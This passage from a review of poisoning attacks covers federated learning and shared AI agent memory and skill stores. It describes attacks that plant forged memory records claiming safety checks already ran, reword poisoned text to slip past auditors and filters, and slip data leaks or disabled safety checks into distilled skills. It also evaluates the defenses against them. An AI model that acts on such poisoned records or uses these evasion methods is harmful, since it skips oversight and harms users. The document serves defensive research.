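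Shejwalkar and colleagues went further and called even the plain average highly robust in production. The evidence for this is weaker, because some of the reported accuracy losses would matter to any keyboard company. According to the paper's introduction, attackers controlling 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10, and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of customer purchases. However, the results section gives a FEMNIST loss of only about two points.

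The paper's measure of damage also favors the plain average. It is the best accuracy the model reached in any round. Against a plain average, the attackers send an update so large that it ruins the model as soon as the server selects one of them, so the best accuracy mostly reflects how far training got before that happened. If attackers make up 0.01% of clients and the server selects 50 clients per round, each round has a 0.5% chance of including an attacker, and the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds is more than 99%. In the production systems the paper mentions, which select up to 5,000 clients at a time, the chance is as high as 39% in every round. A server that uses plain averaging would have to test each new model and be able to go back to an earlier one. Norm-bounding is safer and has almost no downside.

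Khan and colleagues ran a larger test of the plain average. They trained a language model on Stack Overflow posts from about 300,000 users, treating each user as a client and using 50 clients per round. Fang and colleagues' attack did serious damage when 20% of the users, or 60,000 people, were malicious. It had no effect when the share was below about 2%.

The small number of malicious clients can't fully explain this. At a share of 2%, about 64% of rounds would include at least one malicious client, and Blanchard and colleagues had proved that one client can set a plain average to any value. Either the attack was milder than it could have been, or the server's optimizer, Adam, limited its effect by scaling each step according to the size of recent updates. The result therefore doesn't establish that a 2% share of malicious clients is harmless under other attacks or optimizers.

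### Backdoors in a practical setting

The low shares in *Back to the Drawing Board* applied to degradation attacks. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors under conditions they considered practical. They made 1% to 10% of 100 clients malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Attackers could not see honest clients' updates or enlarge their own. The server used plain averaging with no defense, as many real ones do. Of the 14 software platforms they list, only three offer a robust rule. All three offer Krum and two also offer Bulyan, although the z-based attack had defeated both rules in 2019.

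When clients are selected at random, attackers have much less control than earlier papers assumed. Some of those papers assumed a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. According to the paper's calculation, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to have at least four malicious clients among the ten selected in 99% of rounds.

Chen and colleagues compared an ideal setting, in which clients had similar data, equal devices and reliable connections, with a practical one in which all three varied. They averaged the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds because success in the final round may be luck. They also recorded how much the rate fluctuated and how well the model did on its normal task.

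In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the six datasets. In the practical setting, the outcome depended heavily on the dataset:

- On Texas100, a set of hospital records, *EdgeCase* remained consistently effective. It targets rare inputs that honest clients' data hardly cover. Three other backdoors were much weaker.
- On CIFAR10 and on two text datasets, IMDB movie reviews and AGNews news articles, several backdoors still had high success rates.
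- On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, a backdoor that splits its trigger among clients did well at one attacker's share, but accuracy on normal inputs collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice.

Adding malicious clients did not always make a backdoor more reliable. Attacks were most worrying when they succeeded consistently without reducing normal accuracy, as EdgeCase did on Texas100 and the stronger attacks did on text.

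*Model replacement* failed on the shopping and hospital records partly because of the test's rules. The attack works by enlarging malicious updates until they dominate the average, but Chen and colleagues did not allow enlargement because it tends to damage normal accuracy. They also made 1% to 10% of clients malicious, which is 100 to 1,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues call realistic, although both studies describe their conditions as practical. A simulation with 100 clients cannot test a share below 1%.

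### Limiting the attacker's resources but not its methods

The two lines of criticism are compatible because one concerns what the attacker controls and sees, and the other concerns which attack it uses. A defender can often justify assuming that an attacker will control few clients or will not see other clients' updates, but it is much harder to justify assuming that an attacker who knows the aggregation rule would not use that knowledge. An evaluation can therefore fix the attacker's share of clients and access to updates in advance and leave the choice of attack open.

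*Back to the Drawing Board* tested robust rules against adaptive attackers. The attackers controlled very few clients and saw only those clients' data, but they knew the server's rule. They trained a harmful update for the current model and searched for the size that did the most damage under that rule. The paper found that robust rules lose at most one point when attackers control a realistic share of clients. This finding is convincing because the attackers could adapt to the rule, which makes it much stronger evidence than the same result from a test with random noise.

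The share of clients that a test assumes the attacker controls should depend on what each additional client costs. For phones, the price of a device or of a hacked one gives a rough estimate. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider can keep out fake accounts. If it can't, an attacker who adds fake clients, as in PoisonedFL, may reach a large share cheaply. Among ten hospitals, breaking into one gives the attacker 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such a break-in is unlikely because the hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software.

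Any such estimate may be wrong, so a test should also cover higher shares of malicious clients and find where the defense fails. MDAM, for example, withstood a share of 10% on Fashion-MNIST but collapsed at 20%. Theoretical guarantees are a poor substitute for such testing. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean should in theory tolerate shares of up to 25%, but Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with 10% of clients malicious on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding, which has no such guarantee.

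Tests should be just as careful about what the attacker can access. The attacker should have the global models that its clients receive, the data on its own devices, and as many practice runs as it wants. It should not have the honest clients' updates unless it could plausibly intercept them. The server should select clients at random and in realistic numbers, so that the attacker's clients take part only in some rounds.

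Fixing the attacker's share of contributors may be the wrong way to test a lesson store. An account can cost far less than a phone, and because an agent reads only a few lessons per task, one malicious lesson can matter regardless of the store's size.

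## Filters that compare a lesson with other lessons

Robust aggregation compares each client's update with the others and limits the influence of outliers. A lesson filter can do the same with text, but in both cases honest contributions also differ from one another. Legitimate lessons vary widely because agents do different jobs with different software and describe the same discovery in different words. A lesson that resembles no other may be the most valuable one in the store, if its author was the first to get past an obscure error. A filter that looks for outliers must therefore tolerate large differences, which can let malicious lessons through. A filter can instead favor lessons that recur, but then, like Krum, it rewards contributors who agree with each other, and attackers can easily submit lessons that agree.

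For text, it is harder to calculate how far a malicious submission can deviate from honest ones and still pass the filter. Baruch and colleagues could calculate how many standard deviations a malicious update may lie from the honest mean, but lessons have no standard deviation in this sense. Software can convert texts into vectors, called *embeddings*, and measure the distances between them. Those distances depend on the model that computes the embeddings, and they are a poor guide to harm. For example, "back up the database before the upgrade" and "back up the database after the upgrade" are nearly identical as text, but following the second could lose the data. A small deviation also does little harm in one round of federated learning, while an agent may follow a single bad lesson in full.

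Lessons also have fewer comparable items to be checked against than model updates do. All clients in a round compute updates for the same model, while a store may hold only two or three lessons about a given problem. An attacker who supplies a tiny share of the store can therefore supply most of the lessons on that problem.

### How much honest texts vary

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured a textual counterpart of honest variance. Ten agents, two of them malicious, checked climate claims against evidence, and each gave a verdict and a written rationale. The malicious agents gave the majority's verdict and cited real evidence, but their reasoning was unsound. A filter accepted rationales whose embeddings lay within 0.65 radians of the group's center.

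Honest rationales had a median angle of 0.53 radians, but a tenth of them had angles above 0.99. The medians for the four kinds of malicious rationale were between 0.58 and 0.85. Any limit loose enough to keep 90% of the honest rationales would therefore admit more than half of each kind of malicious rationale. Xu and colleagues compare this to *A Little Is Enough*, since the attacker needs to deviate less than honest agents do. This was a pilot with only 80 honest and 40 malicious rationales.

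In a larger test, with 400 honest and 200 malicious rationales, Xu and colleagues compared several filters at a false rejection rate of 5%. The embedding filter caught at most 8% of the malicious rationales. A simpler filter, which measured how many words a rationale shared with most of the others, caught 38% to 80%. They conclude that no filter can work on free-form rationales from agents that vary this much, but the word filter's results don't support so strong a claim. Some attackers had instructions to imitate honest wording, but none optimized their text against the word filter, so the filter might do worse against an adaptive attack.

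A tighter output format helped more than a better filter. It reduced the spread among honest agents about twentyfold without changing the distance of the attacks, so the attacks stood out. Client momentum helps in federated learning for the same reason. A lesson store could require contributors to fill in fixed fields, but the gain would probably be smaller because these agents were all answering the same question, while lessons address many.

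### A-MemGuard

The best-known filter of this kind is A-MemGuard, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, designed for the memory of a single agent. It compares what each stored record would lead the agent to do, because a malicious record can look harmless until a particular task gives it effect. It works in five steps:

1. The agent receives a task and retrieves several related records from memory, four by default.
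2. For each record separately, a language model writes out how that record bears on the task and reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations, the *reasoning path*.
3. A language model reads all the paths together and writes a consensus plan. It then compares each path with the plan and discards the records whose paths are inconsistent with it.
4. A-MemGuard saves the rejected paths in a separate store of past failures.
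5. Before acting, the agent compares its own plan with that store and revises the plan if it resembles an earlier failure.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success rates by over 95%, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *A-MemGuard* gives the same figure. Cuts that large appear mainly at one stage of one attack. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, plants records that the agent retrieves when a task contains a certain trigger. The table shows attack success rates with and without A-MemGuard. The ranges cover two language models and, for AgentPoison, two retrieval methods.

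| Attack and agent | What counts as success | No defense | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, health records | Malicious record retrieved | 100% | 0–2% |
| AgentPoison, health records | Attacker's goal reached | 100% | 6–36% |
| AgentPoison, question answering | Malicious record retrieved | 20–38% | 0–18% |
| AgentPoison, question answering | Attacker's goal reached | 28–54% | 18–43% |
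| Injection through ordinary queries | Attacker's goal reached | 66–67% | 23–26% |

The largest cut in the rows for the attacker's goal is 94%, on the health records agent, so none reaches 95%. The cuts are between 11% and 36% on question answering, and about 62% and 65% for injection through ordinary queries. The figures for the health records agent are multiples of 1/47, which suggests a test set of 47 cases, where a single case would change the result by about two percentage points.

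The defense changed accuracy on legitimate health records tasks by between +1.3 and −11.7 points, depending on the model and retrieval method. It also roughly doubled the amount of text the model processed.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the language model in step 3 with numerical rules, but these had trouble with the variation among honest reasoning paths. One rule grouped the embeddings of the reasoning paths and discarded any that belonged to no group. With a loose limit, the agent did 64% of legitimate tasks correctly, but the attack succeeded 98% of the time. A tighter limit cut attack success to 34% but also cut accuracy to 38%. Another rule discarded paths too far from the average embedding, but the attack succeeded at least 72% of the time at every limit they tried.

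They explain the method's success by the difference between malicious and legitimate reasoning. Across 17 types of application, fewer than 1% of the relations extracted from agents' records appeared in both malicious and legitimate records. That number is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two sets of legitimate records, which might also be small. The malicious records came from an existing dataset, so the comparison doesn't show whether an attacker could write records that lead to more ordinary-looking reasoning.

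A-MemGuard assumes that malicious records make up a small part of memory, but it votes among only the few records retrieved for a task. Three malicious records are just 0.3% of a store of 1,000 lessons, but if they are three of the four retrieved and they agree, they form the consensus. A-MemGuard would then discard the honest record and save its reasoning as a past failure. Retrieving more records helps if most of the additional ones are honest. When Wei and colleagues raised the number retrieved from four to eight, attack success on the health records agent fell from 36% to 4%.

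A-MemGuard did much worse in later tests. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) reports an attack that succeeded against it 100% of the time on a health records agent. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) tested A-MemGuard on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a single tool result plants a record that takes effect in a later session. With a memory that retrieves records by similarity, adding A-MemGuard was followed by a fall in attack success from 80% to 70% for Kimi-K2.5, but attack success rose from 20% to 25% for GPT-5.4 and from 10% to 15% for GLM-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack with or without A-MemGuard.

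### Counting sources instead of lessons

Lessons can recur without an attacker, because several agents may read the same outdated page, receive the same prompt or copy a claim from the shared store. Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, studied how often such repetition misleads a filter. Their system, GovMem, groups observations that share a prompt, tool, source or earlier event, and counts each group once. It also searches for evidence against a lesson, and can admit the lesson, reject it or send it to a person.

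They tested this on 120 candidate lessons from their own project's records. People had labeled each lesson as safe or unsafe to admit. A *correlated* lesson here is one whose supporting observations aren't independent.

| Rule | Unsafe share of admitted lessons | Safe lessons admitted automatically | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count repetitions | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Count distinct sources | 40% | 99% | 0% |
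| Distinct sources, with a check of scope | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 97% | 38% |
| Send all correlated lessons to a person | 3% | 88% | 49% |
| GovMem | 3% | 45% | 69% |

Counting sources instead of repetitions made little difference, because sources with different names can have a common origin. GovMem admitted one unsafe lesson among 31, but it left more than two thirds of the candidates to human reviewers. The simpler rule of sending every correlated lesson to a person was about as safe and needed less review. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues held back for testing, 11% of the lessons GovMem admitted were unsafe (confidence interval 0% to 38%).

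Human reviewers also found the task hard. In a further test, two people examined 133 candidate lessons from the public records of coding agents. They agreed on whether to admit, reject or review a candidate only 59% of the time, and they never both chose to admit one. After settling their differences, they judged none of the 133 safe to admit automatically. An automatic check had approved 11 of them, including routine program output and notes that applied to only one task.

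*Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes a rule for choosing between conflicting memories that limits the effect of repetition. The rule estimates which memories come from the same source and scales their influence so that a source gains nothing by producing more. The rule works only as well as this estimate, so an attacker has reason to disguise a common source.

Jiang and colleagues count people or agents who endorse a lesson after reading it. Each identity can endorse a lesson once, and the lesson becomes available to everybody without further checks after N endorsements. Suppose the attacker controls f identities and an honest reader recognizes a malicious lesson with probability at least q, whatever the earlier readers decided. If nobody raises an objection, the chance that the lesson gets through is at most

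(1 − q)^(N − f)

With N = 10, f = 3 and q = 0.7, this is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%. When f reaches N, the attacker needs no honest endorsements, and the limit is 100%. The calculation also assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If all the honest readers use the same language model and always miss the same lessons, seven reviews catch no more than one would, and the chance rises to 30%. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlated errors raise the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users.

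If anyone rejects a lesson, it goes to a panel of 31 and can continue if 20 members accept it. Requiring more endorsements therefore helps less, because a rejected lesson has this second route. Under one set of assumptions about reviewers, the total risk is at most 0.9% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success.

Communities of up to 90 real agents later used the system to build shared knowledge, and none of 12 malicious entries gained enough endorsements. The malicious entries were fixed in advance, and Jiang and colleagues leave searching for more effective ones against live reviewers as an open problem.

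### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of these rules. It introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which measures what happens after a filter admits a false claim. Six agents work with a shared store for six rounds. In each round, they receive documents, read the claims in the store and propose new ones, citing their sources. The filter can admit a claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or make no decision. Admitted claims become available to all agents in the next round.

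Li and colleagues invented the scenarios so that they would know which claims are true and which documents copy others. In one, two agents read conflicting reports about who will head a county board, and an official record settles the matter two rounds later. At the end, a separate agent, the *consumer*, answers a question using only the store.

Li and colleagues ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared eight policies:

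- Two extremes, admitting everything and admitting nothing, provide reference points.
- Majority vote admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- The independence vote merges sources with nearly identical text and requires two that remain.
- DEPEN, a method from 2009, infers from patterns of agreement which sources copy others, and gives those less weight.
- The rule from Qi and colleagues sends all correlated claims to review.
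- The source-type rule admits a claim only if a recent, authoritative document supports it and nothing contradicts it.
- A language model judge reads the claim and its evidence and decides.

*Damage* is how many times the consumer read the store while it contained a false claim, as a percentage of the count when the policy admits everything. *Adoption* is the fraction of final questions to which the consumer gave the false answer. The table shows ranges over the four models. It omits DEPEN and the review rule because they made the same decisions as the independence vote with three of the models and similar ones with Claude Opus 5. The last column covers only scenarios that had a true answer.

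| Policy | Damage | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Adoption | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 86–100% | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language model judge | 47–100% | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 24–29% | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type rule | 11–15% | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

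With every model, the independence vote admitted a larger share of false claims (12% to 31%) than of true ones (5% to 13%). All the true claims it admitted came from ten scenarios in which an agent received a true report and an independent restatement in the same round. All the false claims it admitted came from 20 scenarios in which the second document was a reworded copy of the first. Merging sources with nearly identical text caught every word-for-word copy, but reworded copies passed as independent sources, and the consumer then gave the false answer in 68% of cases.

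Better detection of copies would fix only part of this, because independent agreement is useful evidence only if independent sources are usually right. When Li and colleagues gave the independence vote perfect knowledge of which documents were copies, it no longer admitted any. But it still admitted false claims in 95% of the scenarios where a second, independent document made the same mistake. It admitted true claims with independent support at about the same rate, 90%.

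The source-type rule did best overall. It kept adoption below 10% and still let the consumer answer most questions correctly. With Llama it admitted only 13% of true claims, but the Llama agents often proposed the same claim many times, and the consumer needed it to be admitted only once. The rule's main weakness was in scenarios without an authoritative source for the answer, where the consumer got no answers right.

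The rule's weak point is the label that marks a document as authoritative. Under the rule, adoption of reworded false copies was 0% when Li and colleagues labeled them as ordinary web pages and 70% when they labeled them as an official register. Every false claim that the rule admitted in the main comparison came from the ten scenarios with the official register label. Its adoption rate of 6% to 9% therefore mainly reflects how many such scenarios the benchmark contains. The rate would be higher in a store where contributors can choose their own labels.

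Two published systems did little to stop false claims. Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicates when it saves them, merged 86% of the claims that Llama agents added and 67% of Gemma's. Much of this merging combined repeated false claims with false ones already in the store, and adoption stayed between 32% and 51%.

The benchmark applied A-MemGuard's consistency check to new claims before storage, comparing them with their sources and the five nearest stored claims. The check rejected none of the false claims from Qwen and Claude Opus 5 agents, 1% from Gemma and 18% from Llama. Adoption was between 33% and 48%, almost the same as with no filter. Each false claim came with a document that supported it, so the check found nothing inconsistent. With Claude Opus 5, it also withheld a third of the true claims. These results don't cover the whole of A-MemGuard, which works when an agent retrieves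 records for a task.

Admission matters so much because the consumer did little to screen out false claims itself. When the store held one false claim and no true one on the same subject, the consumer repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, whichever model it used. When the store also held a true claim, the consumer gave the false answer alone in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. A filter that rejects true claims, as the independence vote did, therefore also removes a protection against the false claims it admits. None of the policies withdrew a claim after admitting it, so all 1,695 false claims they admitted stayed in the store.

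The benchmark also shows that a store can generate agreement by itself. Claude Opus 5 agents proposed 8.3 claims per scenario when they could read the store and 2.2 when they couldn't. The number of false claims admitted hardly changed, because this test admitted every claim. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the extra agreement would mislead a filter that counts support.

These results come from a static test. Every policy was tested on the same false documents, and nobody searched for the claim most likely to pass a particular policy. The reworded copies and false labels each happen to exploit one policy's weak point, so they give some idea of what an adaptive attacker could achieve. But no attacker in the scenarios watches which claims get in and adjusts the next one. The low rates under the source-type rule and the independence vote are therefore best read as minimum losses.

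### Recurring evidence in evolving skills

SkillClaw and similar systems add a pattern to shared skills when it recurs across many session records, so recurrence acts as a filter. In August 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this filter in *When Experience Becomes Instruction* with an attack called PoisonedEvolution. The attacker can read the existing skill and contribute a few session records, but cannot see other users' records, change the software or edit the skill directly.

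Each trial used 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of them from the attacker, and one round of skill writing. The attacker wanted the new skill to contain one of four harmful behaviors: leaking confidential data, deleting source files, installing software from an untrusted place or switching off safety checks. Chen and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for these behaviors and never ran the resulting skills. They counted a trial as a success if the behavior appeared in the text of the new skill.

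The attack succeeded in 546 of 600 SkillClaw trials, or 91%. The rate ranged from 70% when GPT-5.4 wrote the skill to 100% when DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3.5-122B did. On Trace2Skill, which analyzes each record separately before combining the findings, the attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials, or 61.5%. Instructions that weakened safety checks got into 97% of the SkillClaw skills but only 19% of the Trace2Skill ones, while the other three behaviors succeeded at least 67% of the time on both systems. The risk measured on one system could therefore be very different from the risk on another.

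In the main trials, SkillClaw ran without two optional checks, one that judges the quality of each session record and one that verifies a new skill before publication. The 91% therefore applies to SkillClaw's basic process, not its most careful configuration. It is unclear how much the checks would have helped, because they assess quality, not whether a record's contributor is trustworthy. On 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20%, compared with 18% for an agent with no skill, so a check based on ordinary task success might well have approved the poisoned skill.

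The number of malicious records mattered more than their share. In one series of trials with 25 attempts each, one malicious record among 30 succeeded five times, two succeeded 21 times and three succeeded every time. Three among 100 still succeeded 22 times. One in 30 and three in 100 are both about 3%, but the success rates were 20% and 88%. In federated learning, adding honest clients weakens an attack by reducing the attacker's share. Here, more than tripling the pool helped only a little, because three consistent records still looked like a pattern worth saving.

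Chen and colleagues also tried a *provenance-diversity gate*, which checks where the support for a change comes from. It requires records from at least three users and three separate groups of related users, rejects a change if one group supplies most of the support, and penalizes records with very similar text. In a pilot, the gate blocked all 25 poisoned changes that had passed without it and accepted one legitimate change supported by five varied sessions.

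All 25 of those attacks came from a single group, so a rule that requires three groups was bound to reject them. The pilot also assumed that the grouping of users was already known, although recognizing which accounts belong together is the hard part in practice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated fake accounts could imitate diversity. The test included only one legitimate change, so the false rejection rate is unknown. The gate would also always reject a correct lesson that only one or two users had discovered.

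## Filters that judge a lesson's wording, origin or evidence

A filter can also examine each lesson without comparing it with others. Some filters look for suspicious wording. Others check who wrote the lesson and what it drew on, or look for independent evidence that the events it describes took place. An attacker then gains less by submitting many lessons that agree with each other. But the filter fails if the attacker can give a harmful lesson the property the filter checks for.

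### Perplexity, classifiers and auditors

The simplest wording filter measures *perplexity*, or how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or parts of words), it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Ordinary prose has much lower perplexity than gibberish. Some attacks search for effective strings of tokens without regard to readability, and a perplexity limit catches many of these strings. A *classifier* is a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. An *auditor* is a general language model instructed to look for manipulation in each lesson.

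In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of filter against an attack on an agent's choice of tools. In each scenario, the agent can use a safe tool, such as one that diagnoses a server problem, or a legitimate but risky one, such as one that shuts the server down. The attacker adds three records to a memory of 300. These three read like a technical fact, an incident report and a company policy, and all favor the risky tool.

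The table compares MemMorph's attack success rates with those of two older attacks. GCG searches for effective strings of tokens, and PoisonedRAG optimizes passages so that the agent retrieves them. The rates without a filter are for Llama-3-8B on one of the study's three benchmarks.

| Attack | No filter | Perplexity limit | Classifier | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.0% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 16.7% |
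| PoisonedRAG | 50.4% | 38.6% | 29.4% | 22.7% |
| MemMorph | 78.6% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 54.9% |

The perplexity limit cut GCG's success by about three quarters but MemMorph's by only a sixth. MemMorph keeps a record's perplexity low while optimizing it, and measures perplexity with GPT-2, the same model the filter used. It takes no similar step against the classifier or the auditor. An attacker who tested drafts on the auditor would probably succeed more than 54.9% of the time. But the auditor was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and a stronger one might catch more.

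Zhang and colleagues set each filter to reject at most 5% of the legitimate records, and the false rejection rates were 4.7%, 3.9% and 4.3%. They measured these rates on the same 300 records they used to set the limits, so the rates on new records could be higher. They also tried only one setting per filter, so they did not measure how many legitimate records a stricter setting would reject. A stricter perplexity limit could reject many, because it would first reject lessons that contain error codes, file paths and commands, which are hard to predict and common in useful lessons.

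Adding legitimate records weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the memory grew from 300 to 2,000 legitimate records, the attack still succeeded 43.1% of the time with the same three malicious records.

In many memory systems, a language model picks out the important facts and rewrites them before they are stored. The purpose is to save space, but rewriting can also work as a filter. AgentPoison, the 2024 trigger attack, succeeded 72% of the time on a personal assistant that stored text word for word. With systems that rewrite text, it succeeded 31% of the time under A-Mem and 2% under both LangMem and Mem0. On this evidence alone, rewriting looks like a strong defense.

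Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, then designed an attack to survive the rewriting. It words the malicious content so that the system keeps the trigger intact and stores it with the harmful claim. A single planted entry succeeded 89%, 83% and 95% of the time under the same three systems, and the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most four points. The attack worked at least 82% of the time with each of seven language models behind the agent. Wang and colleagues report that it also remains effective against perplexity filters and paraphrasing. AgentPoison's low success rates therefore came from a static test and reflect how poorly that older attack suited these systems.

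### Auditing before and after distillation

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing agents' session records with auditing the skills that software distills from them. The test used 65 poisoned records, each of which presented a harmful action, such as sending data to an outsider, as a routine part of the job. Two systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, turned the records into skills, and a language model judged both the records and the skills.

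| System | Raw records flagged | Distilled skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillX | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, reading records as documents | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, reading records as conversations | 100% | 28.6% |

The drop for SkillX may partly reflect how Ying and colleagues counted. SkillX made 264 skills from the 65 records, about four per record. If only one in four contained the harmful action, even a perfect judge would flag only 25%. The study had no independent check of which skills were harmful. Anything2Skill gives better evidence that distillation hides harmful content, because in document mode it produced about one skill per record. However, it produced skills from only 27 of the 65 records in that mode and from only 7 in conversation mode.

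The judge's decisions also depended heavily on how skills were labeled. It flagged 37% of a sample of SkillX skills when given only their content, but 10% when also given their names and documentation. An auditor should therefore read the raw records as well as the skills, and read each skill at least once without its name and documentation.

Lists of forbidden patterns depended just as much on wording. Sixteen patterns written for SkillX left the trigger rate at 85% on Anything2Skill, which describes the same actions in blander terms. After studying the failures, Ying and colleagues expanded the list to 54 patterns, and the rate fell to 20%. That result is little evidence of how well the list would work against the next change of wording.

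Deleting a poisoned record doesn't delete the skills derived from it. Ying and colleagues found that poisoned skills triggered on ten of 25 tasks, and still triggered on eight after they removed the source records. A task counted as triggered when the system selected a skill that the judge or the pattern list flagged as harmful. No harmful action ran. To remove the derived skills as well, an operator has to know which records each skill came from.

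### What a valid signature proves

The writer of a text computes a *digital signature* from the exact text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the text is true, that the signer is honest, or what the signer had read. If an agent summarizes a poisoned web page and signs the summary, the signature is still valid.

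Signatures have the same limit in federated learning, where they can help a server keep out fake clients but can't stop a registered client from signing a poisoned update.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, combine signatures with a record of descent. Each new memory entry lists its *parents*, the entries that the agent had retrieved when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted entries to 3 for external ones, and a new entry c inherits the worst level among its influential parents:

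trust(c) = max of trust(p) over parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The label of an external source therefore survives any number of rewritings, as long as every link in the chain has a weight above the threshold τ. MemLineage blocks a sensitive action, such as sending money, if the entry used to justify it descends from an external source. The agent can still use the same entry to answer a question.

Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped the first, in which an unregistered writer added the malicious entry. They did not stop an attack that arrived through an authorized channel, or one in which the agent itself summarized malicious material. MemLineage stopped all three. Each result comes from one fixed sequence of events, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it would work. In a small test with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action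 in five of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage.

The defense depends on the weights. Suppose a language model estimates the first link in a chain at 0.9 and each later link at 70% of the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the external label disappears at that point, and the entry counts as trusted because it has no influential parent. Ouyang and Hou also examined attacks that omit the parent or dilute its apparent influence. All three strategies got past the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but the rule against missing parents also blocked one of four legitimate workflows, in which a user had stored an instruction for later.

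Refusing every action that involves untrusted material would block many more legitimate actions. Ouyang and Hou set up 13 sensitive actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, and a blanket rule blocked them all. Checking the source of each individual value, such as a payment's recipient, allowed nine of the actions and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

A shared lesson store is a harder case because MemLineage treats messages from agents on other organizations' computers as external, and nearly every lesson in a public store comes from such an agent. Agents could read these lessons but could not rely on them for anything sensitive unless the operator decided which contributors to trust, which cannot be determined from a signature.

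### From A-MemGuard to SENTINEL

Between October 2025 and August 2026, agent memory went through a cycle of defenses and attacks much like the one in federated learning. It began with A-MemGuard, which discards records that disagree with the consensus. Its designers reported that it cut attack success by over 95%, but in July 2026 Karamchandani and colleagues published FARMA, an attack that defeated it.

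FARMA plants records that look like the agent's own notes on earlier decisions. They state that a required safety check has already taken place, without including any instructions, and the agent skips the check. Later records cite the earlier ones as precedent, and the forged claims become the consensus.

On a health records agent, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three language models, with or without A-MemGuard. It succeeded less often when the agent had access to competing evidence. A-MemGuard lowered FARMA's success rate from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. This may not have been a fair test of A-MemGuard, because the agent's memory apparently held no honest records before the attack, and no consensus filter can work without them.

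Karamchandani and colleagues proposed their own defense, *SENTINEL*, with five layers. The first four check keywords, declared sources and known malicious patterns. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, checks for five signs of forgery, such as stock phrases, claims of a perfect track record, and references to more past runs than the memory contains. Each sign adds at most 0.2 to a score, and SENTINEL rejects a record that scores above 0.5, so a rejection requires at least three signs. Without the Reasoning Guard, the FARMA attack succeeded every time, while removing any other layer made no difference.

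SENTINEL cut FARMA's success to 0% on the health records and shopping agents and to 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 legitimate records. But the test was static, and it was easy because Karamchandani and colleagues had compiled the list of stock phrases from FARMA's templates.

The main tests did not include an attacker who knew SENTINEL's signals. Karamchandani and colleagues ran a preliminary test with such an attacker, using a reworded version of FARMA, and found that the Reasoning Guard gave no significant protection. They mention this among the paper's limitations without giving a success rate, while the abstract reports the 0% and no false positives.

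Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, measured the failure a month later. They rebuilt SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard, gave a language model the list of signals, and asked it to reword the forgeries. One request produced notes that passed the filter and misled the agent. They also built simple versions of earlier kinds of defense. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent, averaged over three scenarios. The reworded forgeries in the table are a fixed set that Rahman and Kim wrote themselves. A skip is legitimate if the agent really has run the check before.

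| Defense | Success of original forgeries | Success of reworded forgeries | Legitimate skips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anomaly detection | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Signatures | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Always run the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 100% |

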